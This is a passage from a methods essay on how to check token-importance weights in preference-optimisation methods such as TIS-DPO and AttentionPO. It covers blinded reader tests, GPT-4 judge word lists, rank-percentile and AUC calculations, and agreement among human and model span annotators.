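The third GAW-PO example is one of the more informative ones. The response labels both osmium tetroxide and aluminium oxide "Strongly basic (acidic)". The word in brackets is right for the first oxide but wrong for the second, which is amphoteric (it reacts with both acids and bases). Dutulescu and colleagues report that "acid" has a low weight where it is correct and a high one where it is wrong. A fixed word list would give it the same weight both times.

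They make a similar point about the code fence, which gets a high weight in the first example, where the prompt forbids extra text, and a low weight in the second, where it doesn't. This comparison is weaker than the one between the two uses of "acid", which are in the same response and so share the same scaling. GAW-PO scales each response separately, so the fence might look lighter in the second example only because another token there scored higher.

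The "acid" example still allows a simpler explanation. The second label repeats the first, so the model may have found it easier to predict. Predictable tokens tend to have small gradients, which pull GAW-PO's score towards zero and the weight towards 0.5. This effect could give the second "acid" a higher weight than the first even if the estimator had no information about chemistry, although it couldn't raise that weight above 0.5.

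A better test would use many such cases. Someone could collect words that appear twice in a rejected response, once correctly and once wrongly, and have people mark the wrong use without seeing the weights. If the wrong use came first for half the words, an estimator that relied only on order or repetition would give the wrong use the higher weight about 50% of the time. A much higher rate for GAW-PO would be good evidence that its weights depend on how a word is used in context.

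### A blinded test

A blinded test would stop readers from finding reasons to justify whatever colouring they see. Each reader gets the prompt, both responses, the preference label, and two colourings of one response. One colouring shows the estimated weights, and the other shows the same weights shuffled among words of the same class, so that nouns swap weights with nouns and verbs with verbs. The reader has to pick the unshuffled one.

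Shuffling weights within a word class makes the false colouring harder to spot. If weights could move to any word, the false colouring would often darken "the" and "of", and readers could spot it without judging any content words. But each class needs enough words. The chosen response about pyramid schemes has only two obvious adjectives, "illegal" and "unethical", and a reader would probably accept either as the darker. Its verbs are more useful, because a swap between "discourage" and "doing" would be easier to notice.

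Readers might also recognise the real colouring if neighbouring words have similar weights, because shuffling breaks up that pattern. To prevent this, the experimenter can produce many shuffles and use one in which neighbouring weights differ by about as much as in the original. The experimenter should also swap weights only within the same part of the response, in case they tend to rise or fall along it.

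Readers who guess will be right 50% of the time on average. With 100 independent trials, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5 / 100}$, or 5 percentage points, and guessers would get 59 or more right only about 4% of the time. A test of this size can easily miss a modest effect. Readers who could identify the true colouring 60% of the time would reach 59 correct in only about six experiments out of ten. With 400 trials, the standard error falls to 2.5 points.

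The trials also have to be independent, so it is better to use a new response for each one. If 20 readers all judge the same five responses, there are 100 answers but only five colourings, and one unusually obvious colouring could produce 20 correct answers. A correlation of 0.2 between answers about the same response would raise the standard error from 5 points to about 11.

If readers score well above 50%, the weights contain information about particular words that matches what readers expect. This measures plausibility but doesn't establish faithfulness. A fixed list of alarming words might also pass the test, so it should have its own trials for comparison. A score near 50% wouldn't prove the weights wrong, since shares of the reward or useful gradients may follow patterns that readers can't see.

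Recent studies with human readers have used parts of this design. In *CafGa* (2025), participants saw three sets of importance scores for a language model's input, one made by a person and two by automatic methods, and chose the one that best informed them of the model's decision logic and correctness. None of the sets was a shuffled version, so the study could not show whether any of them was better than random scores.

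Two studies of image models tested people with questions that had right answers. *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) showed heatmaps to 200 people and asked which class of object the model was focusing on. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) had people predict a classifier's output on examples that the classifier got right half the time, so someone who ignored the explanations and named the true class would score 50%.

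### Finding bugs and suggesting hypotheses

Coloured examples are very good at exposing gross errors. If a bug shifts every weight by one token, the shading falls on the token after each important one. If someone accidentally swaps TIS-DPO's two contrastive models, the weights reverse, and words that should be dark in a refusal are pale. A few pictures are enough to catch mistakes like these, and it would be foolish to train a model without looking at some. A list of the most heavily weighted words, such as Huang and colleagues give for AttentionPO, can catch faults that don't show up in the pictures.

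Coloured examples are also a good source of hypotheses. Leavitt and Morcos want researchers to keep using intuition but to test what it suggests. In the GAW-PO examples, weights seem to peak at the start of an error and then fall. To test this, people could mark where each error begins and ends in a few hundred randomly drawn responses, without seeing the weights. The hypothesis would fail if the first token's weight, relative to the rest of the error, were no higher than it is when the weights are shuffled.

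## What does it show when another model picks the same words?

Researchers can ask another language model which words matter and then check how much weight those words received. This produces a number, rather than the impression readers get from coloured text, and it can cover thousands of responses. Liu and colleagues use an external judge of this kind for the second of their two direct checks on the TIS-DPO weights.

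### GPT-4's word lists

The judge is GPT-4, an OpenAI model that played no part in producing the weights. Liu and colleagues ask it to list the words that make a response harmless, then look up the estimated weights of those words. They report the mean weight and the mean rank percentile, which shows where a word's weight ranks within its response. The heaviest word gets 100%, and a random order would give an average of 50%.

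| Version of TIS-DPO | Contrastive models | Mean weight of listed words | Mean rank percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | DPO with the original labels and with swapped labels | 0.947 | 88.3% |
| S | Fine-tuning on chosen and on rejected responses | 0.882 | 77.8% |
| P | One model under two system prompts | 0.515 | 69.1% |

In a 100-token response, these percentiles correspond to about 13th place for D, 23rd for S and 32nd for P. All three versions rank the words GPT-4 picked well above the middle.

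Liu and colleagues don't consider recall, meaning whether the list covers all the tokens that matter. GPT-4 may well miss some, and if the estimator correctly gives one of these a high weight, that would look like a mistake. An incomplete list still affects the rank percentile, because a heavily weighted token that GPT-4 left out lowers the rank of the listed words.

### A rank percentile by hand

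The invented weights below represent an estimator's output for the sentence "It is illegal to use stolen data for any marketing", with each word treated as one token. A word's rank percentile is the fraction of the other nine words that it outweighs.

| Word | Weight | Words it outweighs | Rank percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| illegal | 3.2 | 9 | 100% |
| stolen | 2.6 | 8 | 88.9% |
| use | 1.9 | 7 | 77.8% |
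| data | 1.4 | 6 | 66.7% |
| any | 1.2 | 5 | 55.6% |
| marketing | 1.1 | 4 | 44.4% |
| is | 0.9 | 3 | 33.3% |
| for | 0.8 | 2 | 22.2% |
| It | 0.7 | 1 | 11.1% |
| to | 0.65 | 0 | 0% |

If the judge lists "illegal", "stolen" and "any", their mean weight is 2.33 and their mean rank percentile is 81.5%.

Now replace the estimator with a rule that uses no information about preferences. It puts the five content words ("illegal", "use", "stolen", "data" and "marketing") above the five function words, in random order within each group. The content words share the top five places, so each gets an average percentile of

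$$\frac{100 + 88.9 + 77.8 + 66.7 + 55.6}{5} = 77.8\%.$$

If the judge picks only content words, this rule scores 78% on average, which matches the figure for version S only by coincidence. The calculation is just an illustration, because a measured baseline would have to use the responses and word lists from the experiment. Still, it shows that a score in the high seventies needn't reflect anything about why people preferred a response.

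In a long response, such a rule scores about 100% minus half the share of words in its top group, so a top group with half the words gives 75%. A rule would reach version D's 88.3% only if its top group contained just 23% or so of the words and still included everything the judge picked. A rule that separates content words from function words probably wouldn't do that, but one that favoured words of disapproval might. Version D's result is therefore harder to explain by such a rule than the other two.

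The length of the judge's list also limits the score. If the judge listed all five content words in the example, a perfect estimator would score only 77.8%, because five words can't all rank first. With three listed words, the maximum is 88.9%. The same percentile can therefore be the maximum for a long list and mediocre for a shorter one.

### What the experiment leaves open

Liu and colleagues give no sample size, confidence interval or baseline for these averages. If the weights were in random order and each response had five listed words, the mean percentile would have a standard error of about 4 points with ten responses and 0.9 points with 200. The gap of 8.7 points between S and P could therefore be weak evidence with ten responses but strong evidence with 200.

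The printed prompt covers only words that make a response harmless. The experiment doesn't test the weights on harmful content in rejected responses, which make up half of every training pair. An estimator could rank "illegal" correctly in every refusal and still give the wrong weights to instructions for hiding money offshore.

The prompt also gives GPT-4 a worked example. The example reuses a prompt that the paper uses to illustrate its weights, and its list of harmless words includes "use" and "any", which few readers would choose as reasons for calling a response harmless. If Liu and colleagues wrote the example after looking at the estimated weights, they may have taught GPT-4 to pick the kinds of words their estimator favours. An example from another dataset, written before anyone computed the weights, would remove this doubt.

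One of the averages, 0.515, is impossible under the published settings if it covers only chosen responses, because the clamp keeps every token weight in those responses at or above 0.607. Weights in rejected responses can go as low as 0.223, so Liu and colleagues may have included some rejected responses. That would make the results hard to interpret, because a low rank for a harmless word in a rejected response is a success for TIS-DPO.

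An unstated rescaling is another possible explanation, and the other averages make it more likely. If 0.947 were an unscaled average over chosen responses, the clamped log ratios of the listed words would average less than zero, and the negative model would tend to favour the words that make a response harmless. On a scale from 0 to 1, 0.947 would be near the top, but if the weights had been scaled to average 1, it would be slightly below average. The mean weights are therefore hard to interpret without knowing the scale, but the percentiles stay the same under any rescaling that keeps the order.

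GPT-4 also judged the win rates, which compare the responses of the finished models. The three versions rank in the same order on agreement and win rate, with D first and P last. This is only weak confirmation, because three versions can be ordered in just six ways, so chance alone would produce the match one time in six, compared with one time in 120 for five versions.

Using the same judge to measure agreement and win rate makes the match even less informative. Suppose GPT-4 rates refusals higher when they say outright that a plan is illegal. It would list "illegal" among the harmless words and prefer the model whose training put most weight on such words. Agreement and win rate would then rise together because of GPT-4's preference, whether or not people share it.

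Even a flawless version of this experiment would mainly measure salience, because GPT-4 reads the finished text and lists what stands out, much as a person would. Close agreement with a judge's list is therefore indirect evidence, at best, that a weight measures a share of the reward. For a refusal like the earlier one, close agreement would count against that claim, because "illegal" stands out but earns no share.

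### A stronger version of the test

A better experiment could ask the judge which words make a chosen response better than its rival, and which words make a rejected response worse. As a control, it could also ask which words best convey the topic. If the estimated weights matched the topic words just as well, the estimator would probably have found informative words in general rather than the ones behind the preference.

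#### Several judges, asked several times

With only one judge, nobody can tell which choices are peculiar to it. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) checks this for whole-response labels. One model labelled 2,400 responses, then three others relabelled all of them. The paper reports raw agreement, the agreement expected by chance, and Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. It then rebuilds the preference pairs from the new labels, and 91.7% keep their direction while 1.2% reverse. For token weights, the equivalent check would be whether D still beats S and S still beats P under every judge.

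The correction for chance is essential for word lists because most words are on nobody's list. If two judges each pick 10% of the words at random, they agree on 82% of all words on average, nearly all of them words that neither judge picked. Kappa is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by 1 minus the chance agreement. Observed agreement of 91% would therefore give a kappa of $(0.91 - 0.82)/(1 - 0.82)$, or 0.5.

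Judges may also disagree more about word importance than about other material. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), two judge models read explanations of a third model's behaviour and predicted its answers to changed questions. They made exactly the same prediction in 52.7% of cases when the explanation was a written chain of reasoning, but in only 35.9% when it was a set of feature importances put into words with a template.

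Agreement among the judges also shows how high an estimator could reasonably score. The experimenter can score one judge's list against the others' with the same measure used for the weights. If the judges barely agree, a modest score doesn't necessarily mean the estimator is poor. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026), human annotators marking translation errors had an F1 score of only 0.45 against each other (1 is perfect overlap), and each of four models scored 0.30 to 0.31 against the humans.

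Adding judges reduces the influence of one model's quirks but can't remove errors that the models share. Language models learn from much of the same text, and they may all associate "illegal" with danger and overlook a polite evasion. The estimators are built from language models too, so part of their agreement with the judges may come from this shared training text. Choosing judges from different developers would help, as would excluding any model that supplied preference labels or graded the trained models.

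A judge can also give different answers when asked the same question again. *Rating Roulette* (2025) tested this with ratings of whole texts. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations, the most reliable judge gave the same verdict in all three runs in only 61.3% of cases. For word lists, the experimenter could query each judge ten times and record how often it picks each word, since a word picked nine times is a safer choice than one picked twice.

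*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for German public-sector tasks, used a design of this size, sampling 200 cases per task and scoring each one ten times with the same judge. The 95% confidence intervals for the mean scores were 0.009 to 0.021 wide, about as large as the typical gap between neighbouring models in the ranking. Noise of that size could easily reverse the order of two similar estimators, though it would not hide the difference between a good one and a useless one.

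Repeating a judgment shows only whether the judge is stable. A judge that always picked the longest word in a sentence would be perfectly consistent, whether or not that word mattered. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), two small models scored each response three times. The model that gave identical scores in 97.3% of cases matched human ratings less well than the one that did so in 92.3%.

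#### Matching words to tokens

The judge picks words but the estimator scores tokens, so the experimenter has to match each picked word to its tokens. A list of words isn't enough for this, because the same word can occur more than once. If "use" appears three times in a refusal, perhaps only one occurrence is part of the objection. The judge should therefore return the response with markers around the words it picks, or quote enough of the sentence to identify them.

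The program that reads the judge's output also has to check the quotations. *Text2Grad* (2025) uses GPT-4o to mark good and bad passages in responses, then removes any passage that doesn't appear word for word in the original. Fewer than 2.5% failed to match.

Words of several tokens also need a rule for combining the token weights. Suppose "unethical" consists of "un" and "ethical", with weights of 3 and 1. The word's weight is 2 if the rule takes the average and 3 if it takes the maximum. Once a model has written "un", the rest of the word may be easy to predict, so an estimator based on probabilities could put most of its weight on the first piece. Averaging would then give long words lower weights. Either rule is defensible, but the experimenter should choose one before seeing the results, or report both.

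The same text can split into different tokens depending on what surrounds it. Huang and colleagues had this problem with AttentionPO, because the response is inside a longer judging prompt when they extract the attention weights but in a different context during training. They match the two versions by edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one sequence into the other. In most cases more than 95% of the tokens match, and the others get a weight of 0. In an agreement test it would be better to drop unmatched tokens, since a weight of 0 ranks them last for a reason unrelated to importance.

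#### Measures that don't depend on the length of the list

The area under the ROC curve (AUC) avoids the ceiling on the rank percentile. It is the probability that a randomly chosen listed word has a higher weight than a randomly chosen unlisted one. However long the list is, a perfect estimator gets 1 and random weights average 0.5. In the ten-word example, "illegal" and "stolen" each outweigh all seven unlisted words and "any" outweighs five, so the listed word has the higher weight in 19 of 21 comparisons, and the AUC is 0.90.

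The two measures are closely related. If the judge lists $k$ of a response's $n$ tokens and the AUC is $A$, then

$$\text{mean rank percentile} = \frac{A\,(n-k) + (k-1)/2}{n-1}.$$

The first term in the numerator counts the unlisted tokens that an average listed token outweighs, and the second counts the other listed tokens it outweighs. This formula converts the percentiles that Liu and colleagues report into AUCs for any assumed length of GPT-4's lists. The table does this for long responses in which GPT-4 always lists the same share of tokens.

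| Version | AUC if GPT-4 lists 5% of tokens | If 10% | If 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| S | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| P | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.74 |

Version D does well under every assumption. Version P would rank a listed token above an unlisted one about seven times in ten, and a simple rule might do just as well.

Average precision depends more than AUC does on which tokens rank at the very top. To compute it, we rank the tokens from heaviest to lightest, find the fraction of tokens up to and including each listed token that are on the list, and average those fractions. In the ten-word example, the listed words rank first, second and fifth, so the fractions are 1, 1 and 3/5, and the average precision is 0.87. Random weights give an average precision roughly equal to the share of tokens on the list.

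Suppose a response has 100 tokens and the judge lists five, but the five heaviest tokens are all commas and the listed words rank sixth to tenth. The mean rank percentile is 93% and the AUC is 0.95, but the average precision is only 0.35. Errors at the top of the order matter for training when a few tokens carry much of the weight, as in AttentionPO. However, incomplete lists lower average precision the most, because a heavy token that the judge omitted counts as an error at the top. Asking the judge to score every phrase in the response, instead of listing a few words, would ease this problem, which led Liu and colleagues to ignore recall.

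#### Baselines and resampling

A score means little without a simple baseline to compare it with. Word rarity is an obvious one, since a judge will nearly always pick a rare word like "unethical" over "the". The experimenter can rank words by their rarity in a large general corpus and score that ranking against the same lists. Another baseline is position. Refusals often state their objection at the start, so a rule that gives earlier words higher weights could do surprisingly well on safety data and fail on a summary. Each token's surprisal under a single language model is also worth trying, because it uses a model but no preferences.

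A better test would check whether the estimator adds anything beyond word rarity and position combined. For each word on the judge's list, the experimenter could find unlisted words in the same response with similar rarity and position, and count how often the listed word has the higher estimated weight. This would happen about half the time for an estimator that relied only on those two features. If it happened 80% of the time for version D, rarity and position could not account for its agreement with GPT-4.

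To get a confidence interval, the experimenter should resample whole responses. If the test has 200 responses, the experimenter draws 200 at random with replacement, recomputes the score, and repeats this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the scores forms the interval. Resampling single words would make the interval too narrow, because words from one response share a topic, a ranking and a judge's reading of the text. To compare two estimators, the experimenter should score both on the same responses in each draw and record the difference.

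Small samples can provide very little evidence. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) asked language models whether extracted passages justified the outcome of a human-rights case, and compared their answers with an expert's. Several models reached what is usually called fair agreement. But the paper used only 30 documents, and its resampled intervals showed that the agreement scores weren't reliable.

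### Using the judge's choices as weights

If a model's ratings are good enough to serve as the standard for token weights, they could also replace the estimator. Huang and colleagues tried this as an alternative to reading AttentionPO's weights from attention. They prompted Llama-3-8B-Instruct to score the importance of every token in a response from 1 to 5. This was the same model they were about to train, not an external judge.

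Some of the model's score reports were malformed, and it often failed to reproduce every token of the response. Huang and colleagues therefore let it divide the response into words or phrases and score those, from 1 for filler to 5 for critical content. It still couldn't copy the text perfectly, so they kept only the pairs in which at least 90% of the tokens in both responses matched a scored phrase. This left 10,111 of 59,876 training pairs, or 17%. To make up for the smaller dataset, they trained for five epochs instead of one.

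| Training method | AlpacaEval, length-controlled win rate | MT-Bench, score out of 10 | Arena-Hard, win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 49.0% | 6.73 | 54.0% |
| AttentionPO | 60.8% | 7.19 | 52.1% |
| Verbal scores as weights | 58.0% | 6.89 | 61.4% |

The verbal scores beat plain DPO on all three benchmarks and beat AttentionPO on one. Huang and colleagues suggest that scoring phrases instead of tokens may explain the weaker results on the other two. But the runs also differ in their training data and number of epochs. The filter probably favoured shorter responses, which are easier to copy, and five epochs on a small dataset can have a different effect from one epoch on a large one. A run of plain DPO on the same 10,111 pairs for five epochs would have shown how much the scores contributed.

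The prompt also limits what the scores can mean. The model is given the question and one response, without the other response or the preference label, and is told to rate how important each part is to the question. It might reasonably give a 5 to "Paris" in a bad answer about the capital of France, although the name had nothing to do with why people rejected the answer.

The trouble with copying is probably partly due to the small model. *Text2Grad* required GPT-4o to write a critique before marking any passage, and reports that fewer than 3% of its annotations were incorrect. Most of those errors were passages that were too broad or only loosely tied to the critique. *Text2Grad* then trains a reward model on the marked passages and uses its output to reward or penalise individual tokens. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) is more cautious. In its three other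 marking tasks, models agreed only moderately with skilled people but made errors at a similar rate.

A judge can copy accurately and make sensible choices but still miss the tokens that affect the outcome. *JuDi* (2026) makes an unusually direct comparison in speculative decoding, where a small draft model proposes tokens and a larger target model checks them. Generation is faster if the target model accepts harmless differences, so developers want to know which tokens could make the answer wrong. One existing method, AutoJudge, finds them with rollouts. It tries alternative tokens, has a model complete the solution, and checks whether the final answer changes.

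JuDi tested whether a language model could provide these labels more cheaply. It used 2,000 grade-school mathematics problems that the target model solved and the draft model got wrong. Qwen3-Max was given each problem with both solutions and marked the words that led to the wrong answer, at a total cost of about $10. JuDi then trained a simple classifier on these marks, as AutoJudge does with its own labels. When only a small loss of accuracy was acceptable, the classifier trained on Qwen3-Max's marks consistently did worse than the one trained on rollout labels.

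The authors think that Qwen3-Max may mark tokens that look suspicious but don't change the final answer. If so, its labels would reflect salience, when the task called for the effect of replacing a token. The amount of data could also matter, because AutoJudge learned from the full training set and Qwen's labels covered only 2,000 problems. The comparison also comes from mathematics, where a single wrong number can decide the outcome. A judge might do better at explaining why people prefer one refusal to another, but we couldn't check its explanation with rollouts, because preferences have no answer key.

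In one of the published examples, two runners have a week to cover 30 miles, and the draft model miscalculates how far each has gone after four days. Qwen3-Max is told to mark only the tokens that introduce an error, but it marks seven passages. The first is a real mistake, since three days at two-thirds of a mile come to 2 miles, not 8. The second is also a mistake, giving the other runner 10 miles on the fourth day when she should have 3. But the third is the total of 19 miles, which is the correct sum of the numbers before it, and two of the later passages only repeat totals that Qwen has already marked. An estimator that put its weight on the two original mistakes and little on their consequences would lose points against this list, even though it had followed the instructions more closely than Qwen did.

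## Can human annotators supply the missing reference?

People provide the preference labels, so they are an obvious source for a list of the words that mattered. Liu and colleagues suggest human-annotated data as future work to make TIS-DPO more effective, but don't mention using it to check the weights. A check against human annotations would test different things depending on what the annotators were asked.

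### What annotators can mark

The most direct method is to ask annotators to choose the better response and then mark the words that decided their choice. The marks measure salience, but they are weaker evidence about the effect of replacing a word, because annotators can be wrong about that effect.

Annotators can instead mark errors and rate how serious each one is. Translation researchers do this with Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), which usually deducts 5 points for a major error, 1 for a minor one and 0.1 for a punctuation error. A translation with one major error, two minor ones and a misplaced comma loses 7.1 points, and the major error accounts for 70% of the deduction. That figure is a share of the reward under MQM's convention, which assigns each deduction to the marked error, whereas DPO's convention could assign part of it to an earlier word that made the error likely.

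Error marks are of little use for good responses. The word "illegal" isn't an error in a refusal, so annotators would leave it unmarked whether or not it deserved a high weight.

Annotators could also make the smallest edit that would reverse their preference, such as changing "won't" to "will" in the refusal. This measures the effect of replacing words, and other people can check it by comparing the edited response with the other response. But an edit doesn't give each word its own value. The chosen response about hacked customer data calls the plan unethical and also recommends asking customers for permission. If either part would be enough for the response to win, changing only one wouldn't reverse the preference, so the smallest edit has to change both.

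None of these requests measures gradient usefulness, which depends on probabilities inside a model that readers can't see.

### What annotators have produced

For *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) collected error marks to train reward models. Workers read a question, some source passages and one answer from a language model. They marked any span that was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, and any factual claim that was wrong or unsupported by the passages. They also noted missing information and rewrote the answer to fix every problem. After reviewing about 70 attempts at a qualifying task, Wu and colleagues kept 15 workers, who annotated about 3,350 answers. Each answer took about six minutes and cost $1.65.

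Two workers annotated the same 300 answers, and they seldom agreed on exactly where an error began and ended. They agreed much more often about larger units:

- whether a clause-sized piece of a sentence was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent (83% of pieces)
- whether a sentence contained a factual error (92% of sentences)
- whether the answer was complete (85% of answers)

These percentages include agreement by chance. Workers labelled 75% of the answers incomplete, so two people labelling at random at that rate would agree 62.5% of the time. After correcting for chance, the 85% agreement on completeness becomes a kappa of 0.6, which is respectable but less impressive.

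Marks like these could be used to check whether an estimator weights the right clause, but not whether it weights the right word within that clause. Token weights are supposed to be informative at the scale of individual words, but Wu and colleagues discarded marks for irrelevance, repetition or incoherence that covered fewer than five words, because most of them carried little information or came from very strict workers.

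Professional translators don't agree much better on exact spans. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* examines data from WMT, an annual machine translation conference. The 2023 data use MQM, with three rounds of annotation for two language pairs. The 2025 data cover 14 language pairs and use Error Span Annotation (ESA), in which annotators rate each error's severity but don't label its type. In both datasets, different annotators' marked characters overlapped with an F1 score of 0.43. In the 2023 data, agreement was 0.45 for major errors and 0.33 for minor ones.

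In Mu-SHROOM, a 2025 competition, systems had to find the exact spans of hallucinations (fluent but false or unsupported content) in language model output in 14 languages. The competition drew 2,618 submissions from 43 teams. Annotators often disagreed about which words to mark, so the reference includes soft labels, which record the share of annotators who marked each character.

### Scoring weights when annotators disagree

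Suppose three annotators mark the words that decided their preference for "Sorry, I won't. That's illegal." Ana marks "illegal", Ben marks "That's illegal" and Cleo marks "won't". Two hypothetical estimators, X and Y, assign the same five weights to the words in different orders.

| Word | Marked by | Share of annotators | Weight from X | Weight from Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorry | nobody | 0 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
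| I | nobody | 0 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| won't | Cleo | 1/3 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| That's | Ben | 1/3 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| illegal | Ana, Ben | 2/3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

A majority vote keeps only "illegal". Both estimators rank it first, so both get a perfect AUC of 1, although Y gives its lowest weight to the word that decided Cleo's choice.

Overlap compares an estimator with each annotator separately. The F1 score of two sets of words is twice the number they share, divided by the sum of their sizes. An estimator produces weights rather than a set, so the experimenter must choose how many of its heaviest words to count. If only the heaviest word counts, X and Y both pick "illegal" and score 1 against Ana, 0.67 against Ben and 0 against Cleo, an average of 0.56. With the two heaviest words, X averages 0.61 and Y averages 0.39.

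Correlation with the share of annotators needs no cut-off. Write $w_t$ for a word's weight, $s_t$ for the share who marked it, and bars for averages over the response. Then

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (w_t - \bar w)(s_t - \bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (w_t - \bar w)^2 \, \sum_t (s_t - \bar s)^2}}.$$

| Score | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| AUC against the majority vote | 1 | 1 |
| Average overlap, heaviest word | 0.56 | 0.56 |
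| Average overlap, two heaviest words | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Correlation with the share who marked each word | 0.92 | 0.07 |

Correlation is the best of these for continuous weights because it uses all the weights and all the marks. One very large weight can dominate it, so it would be sensible to report a rank correlation too for an estimator as uneven as AttentionPO. Correlation is also undefined for a response that nobody marks. Kasner and colleagues had a similar problem with overlap, and scored a text separately if either annotator left it blank. They gave it 1 if both did and $1/(1+m)$ if the other annotator made $m$ marks. For weights, the experimenter could check whether they are nearly equal within each response that everyone left blank.

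Soft labels count every mark as an opinion, including careless ones. If Cleo clicked "won't" by accident, X gets credit for matching a mistake. Asking the same people to mark some responses again a week later would help separate carelessness from real differences of opinion.

The shares also depend on who was on the panel. In the competition that Mu-SHROOM grew out of, five annotators judged each output as a whole, and the majority decided the label. *SemEval-2024 Shared Task 6* (2024) notes that a larger pool of annotators might have separated more clearly the outputs that most people call hallucinations from those that few do. If half of all readers would mark a word, the share of a five-person panel that marks it has a standard error of 22 percentage points.

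### Why human agreement sets the scale

Noise in the panel limits the score of even a perfect estimator. Suppose two separate panels of five annotators mark the important words in the same responses, and the share of annotators marking each word correlates at 0.6 between the panels. An estimator that gave the true share of all readers who would mark each word would correlate with either panel at only $\sqrt{0.6}$, or about 0.77. This is higher than 0.6 because only one side of the comparison has sampling noise. A score of 0.5 would then be about two-thirds of the maximum. If the panels had correlated at 0.9, the maximum would be about 0.95, and a score of 0.5 would be just over half of it.

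Annotators' agreement with each other is a useful benchmark, but an estimator can exceed it without being good. In the five-word example, the annotators' average overlap with each other is only 0.22, because Cleo shares no words with the others. An estimator that picks only "illegal" scores 0.56 because it picks the most popular word, even though it uses no information about refusals. A fairer test leaves out one annotator at a time and scores both that person and the estimator against the remaining ones. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* uses a similar method, replacing one round of human annotation at a time with a model's. It still warns that when annotators agree only weakly, a model isn't necessarily a good substitute for them, even if it agrees with them more than they agree with each other.

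Low agreement can also come from one bad set of annotations. For translations from English into Hindi and into Thai, agreement between two rounds of human annotation was close to or below zero, the level expected by chance. A language model agreed with one round much more than with the other, which suggests a problem with one of them. An experimenter who used the average of the two rounds as the reference would have attributed its errors to the estimator.

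High agreement isn't always reassuring either, because it can come from a simple rule in the instructions. Annotators scoring translations into Egyptian Arabic had an agreement above 0.90, where 1 is perfect. Most other language pairs fell short of 0.667, a common minimum for drawing even tentative conclusions. Agreement was high for Egyptian Arabic because about 60% of the translations were in Modern Standard Arabic, and annotators had to give zero to anything in the wrong variety. Similarly, if annotators had to mark every mention of the law in a refusal, they would agree almost perfectly, and an estimator could match them without any information about preferences.

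### Can language models do the marking?

Human annotation costs far more than model annotation. Kasner and colleagues paid crowdworkers about $500 to mark errors in 1,000 short texts, while o3-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, cost $3.60 for the same number. If models reproduced human marks closely, a reference for token weights would cost very little.

So far, human annotators have not supplied the missing reference, at least for translation. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B on the two WMT datasets. The table gives F1 scores.

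| Data | What has to match | People with each other | Models with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, MQM | Characters | 0.43 | 0.27–0.39 |
| 2023, MQM | Spans of major errors | 0.45 | 0.31–0.43 |
| 2023, MQM | Spans of minor errors | 0.33 | 0.12–0.17 |
| 2025, ESA | Characters | 0.43 | 0.16–0.18 |
| 2025, ESA | Spans of major errors | 0.32 | 0.21–0.22 |
| 2025, ESA | Spans of minor errors | 0.23 | 0.12–0.16 |

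On character overlap, the models come closer to people on the 2023 data than on the 2025 data. They may have seen the 2023 annotations in training, and are less likely to have seen the 2025 ones. But the 2025 data also include harder languages, such as Maasai and Bhojpuri, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from prior exposure to the annotations. The best systems in the 2025 WMT contest for automatic error detection, which were also based on language models, reached a character F1 of only 9 to 13%, compared with 47% for people.

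Some of the gap may come from errors in locating the spans. At least 80% of the positions the models gave didn't match the text they quoted, so the researchers searched for the quotation and took its first occurrence, which can be the wrong one.

Kasner and colleagues found a smaller gap when the task was to mark errors in weather forecasts, phone descriptions and football reports. The best models from late 2024 and early 2025 agreed with crowdworkers about as well as two people agreed with each other. For propaganda techniques in news articles, the expert annotators' agreement with each other was 0.31 on γ, a measure that corrects for chance and gives credit for near misses. The best model's agreement with the experts was 0.16.

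The researchers then checked some of the annotations themselves. They judged 49.5% of 216 model annotations fully correct, without knowing which model had made each one, and 45% of 108 crowdworker annotations correct. Even the correct model annotations shared only 51% of their characters with human ones, or 24% if the error type also had to match.

Correct marks can overlap so little because annotators often miss errors. Suppose a text has ten errors of equal length, and two annotators each find four of them at random. On average they share 1.6, which gives an F1 of 0.4 even though every mark is correct. As with GPT-4's word lists, such omissions would lower an accurate estimator's score. One remedy is to pool the marks from people and models, then have other people judge each one without knowing where it came from.

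Models can also suggest marks for people to accept or reject. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* cites an experiment in which annotators marked 1.6 spans per segment with a model's help and 0.5 without it. But if suggestions draw annotators towards the spans a model would mark, using those marks to check token weights would favour estimators built from language models. People who see no suggestions should therefore mark at least a random sample of responses, so that the experimenter can check whether the estimator scores better on the assisted marks.

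### Do people know which words moved them?

A more basic objection is that annotators may not know which words decided their preference. Someone might prefer a refusal because it sounds calm, then mark "illegal" because it is the easiest reason to defend. Agreement between annotators wouldn't expose this, since they could all give the same respectable reason. The marks would still be good evidence of which words are salient, but not of which words caused the choice.

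Marked errors avoid this problem because others can check them, as with the claim that aluminium oxide is strongly basic, without relying on the annotator's insight into their own mind. Wu and colleagues report that their workers agreed more about each type of error than about which of two answers was better. They attribute this to the more concrete definitions of the error types.

This reply is convincing for factual mistakes, but it only establishes that an error is real, and a real error can have had no effect on the preference. Wu and colleagues collected preferences from the same workers but didn't ask them to mark the errors behind each choice, so the marks don't show which errors decided a comparison. To find out, an experimenter could correct one marked error at a time and ask new readers to compare the responses again. If correcting the chemistry error changed nobody's choice but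 making the opening politer did, the error marks would be the wrong reference for an estimator meant to explain preferences.

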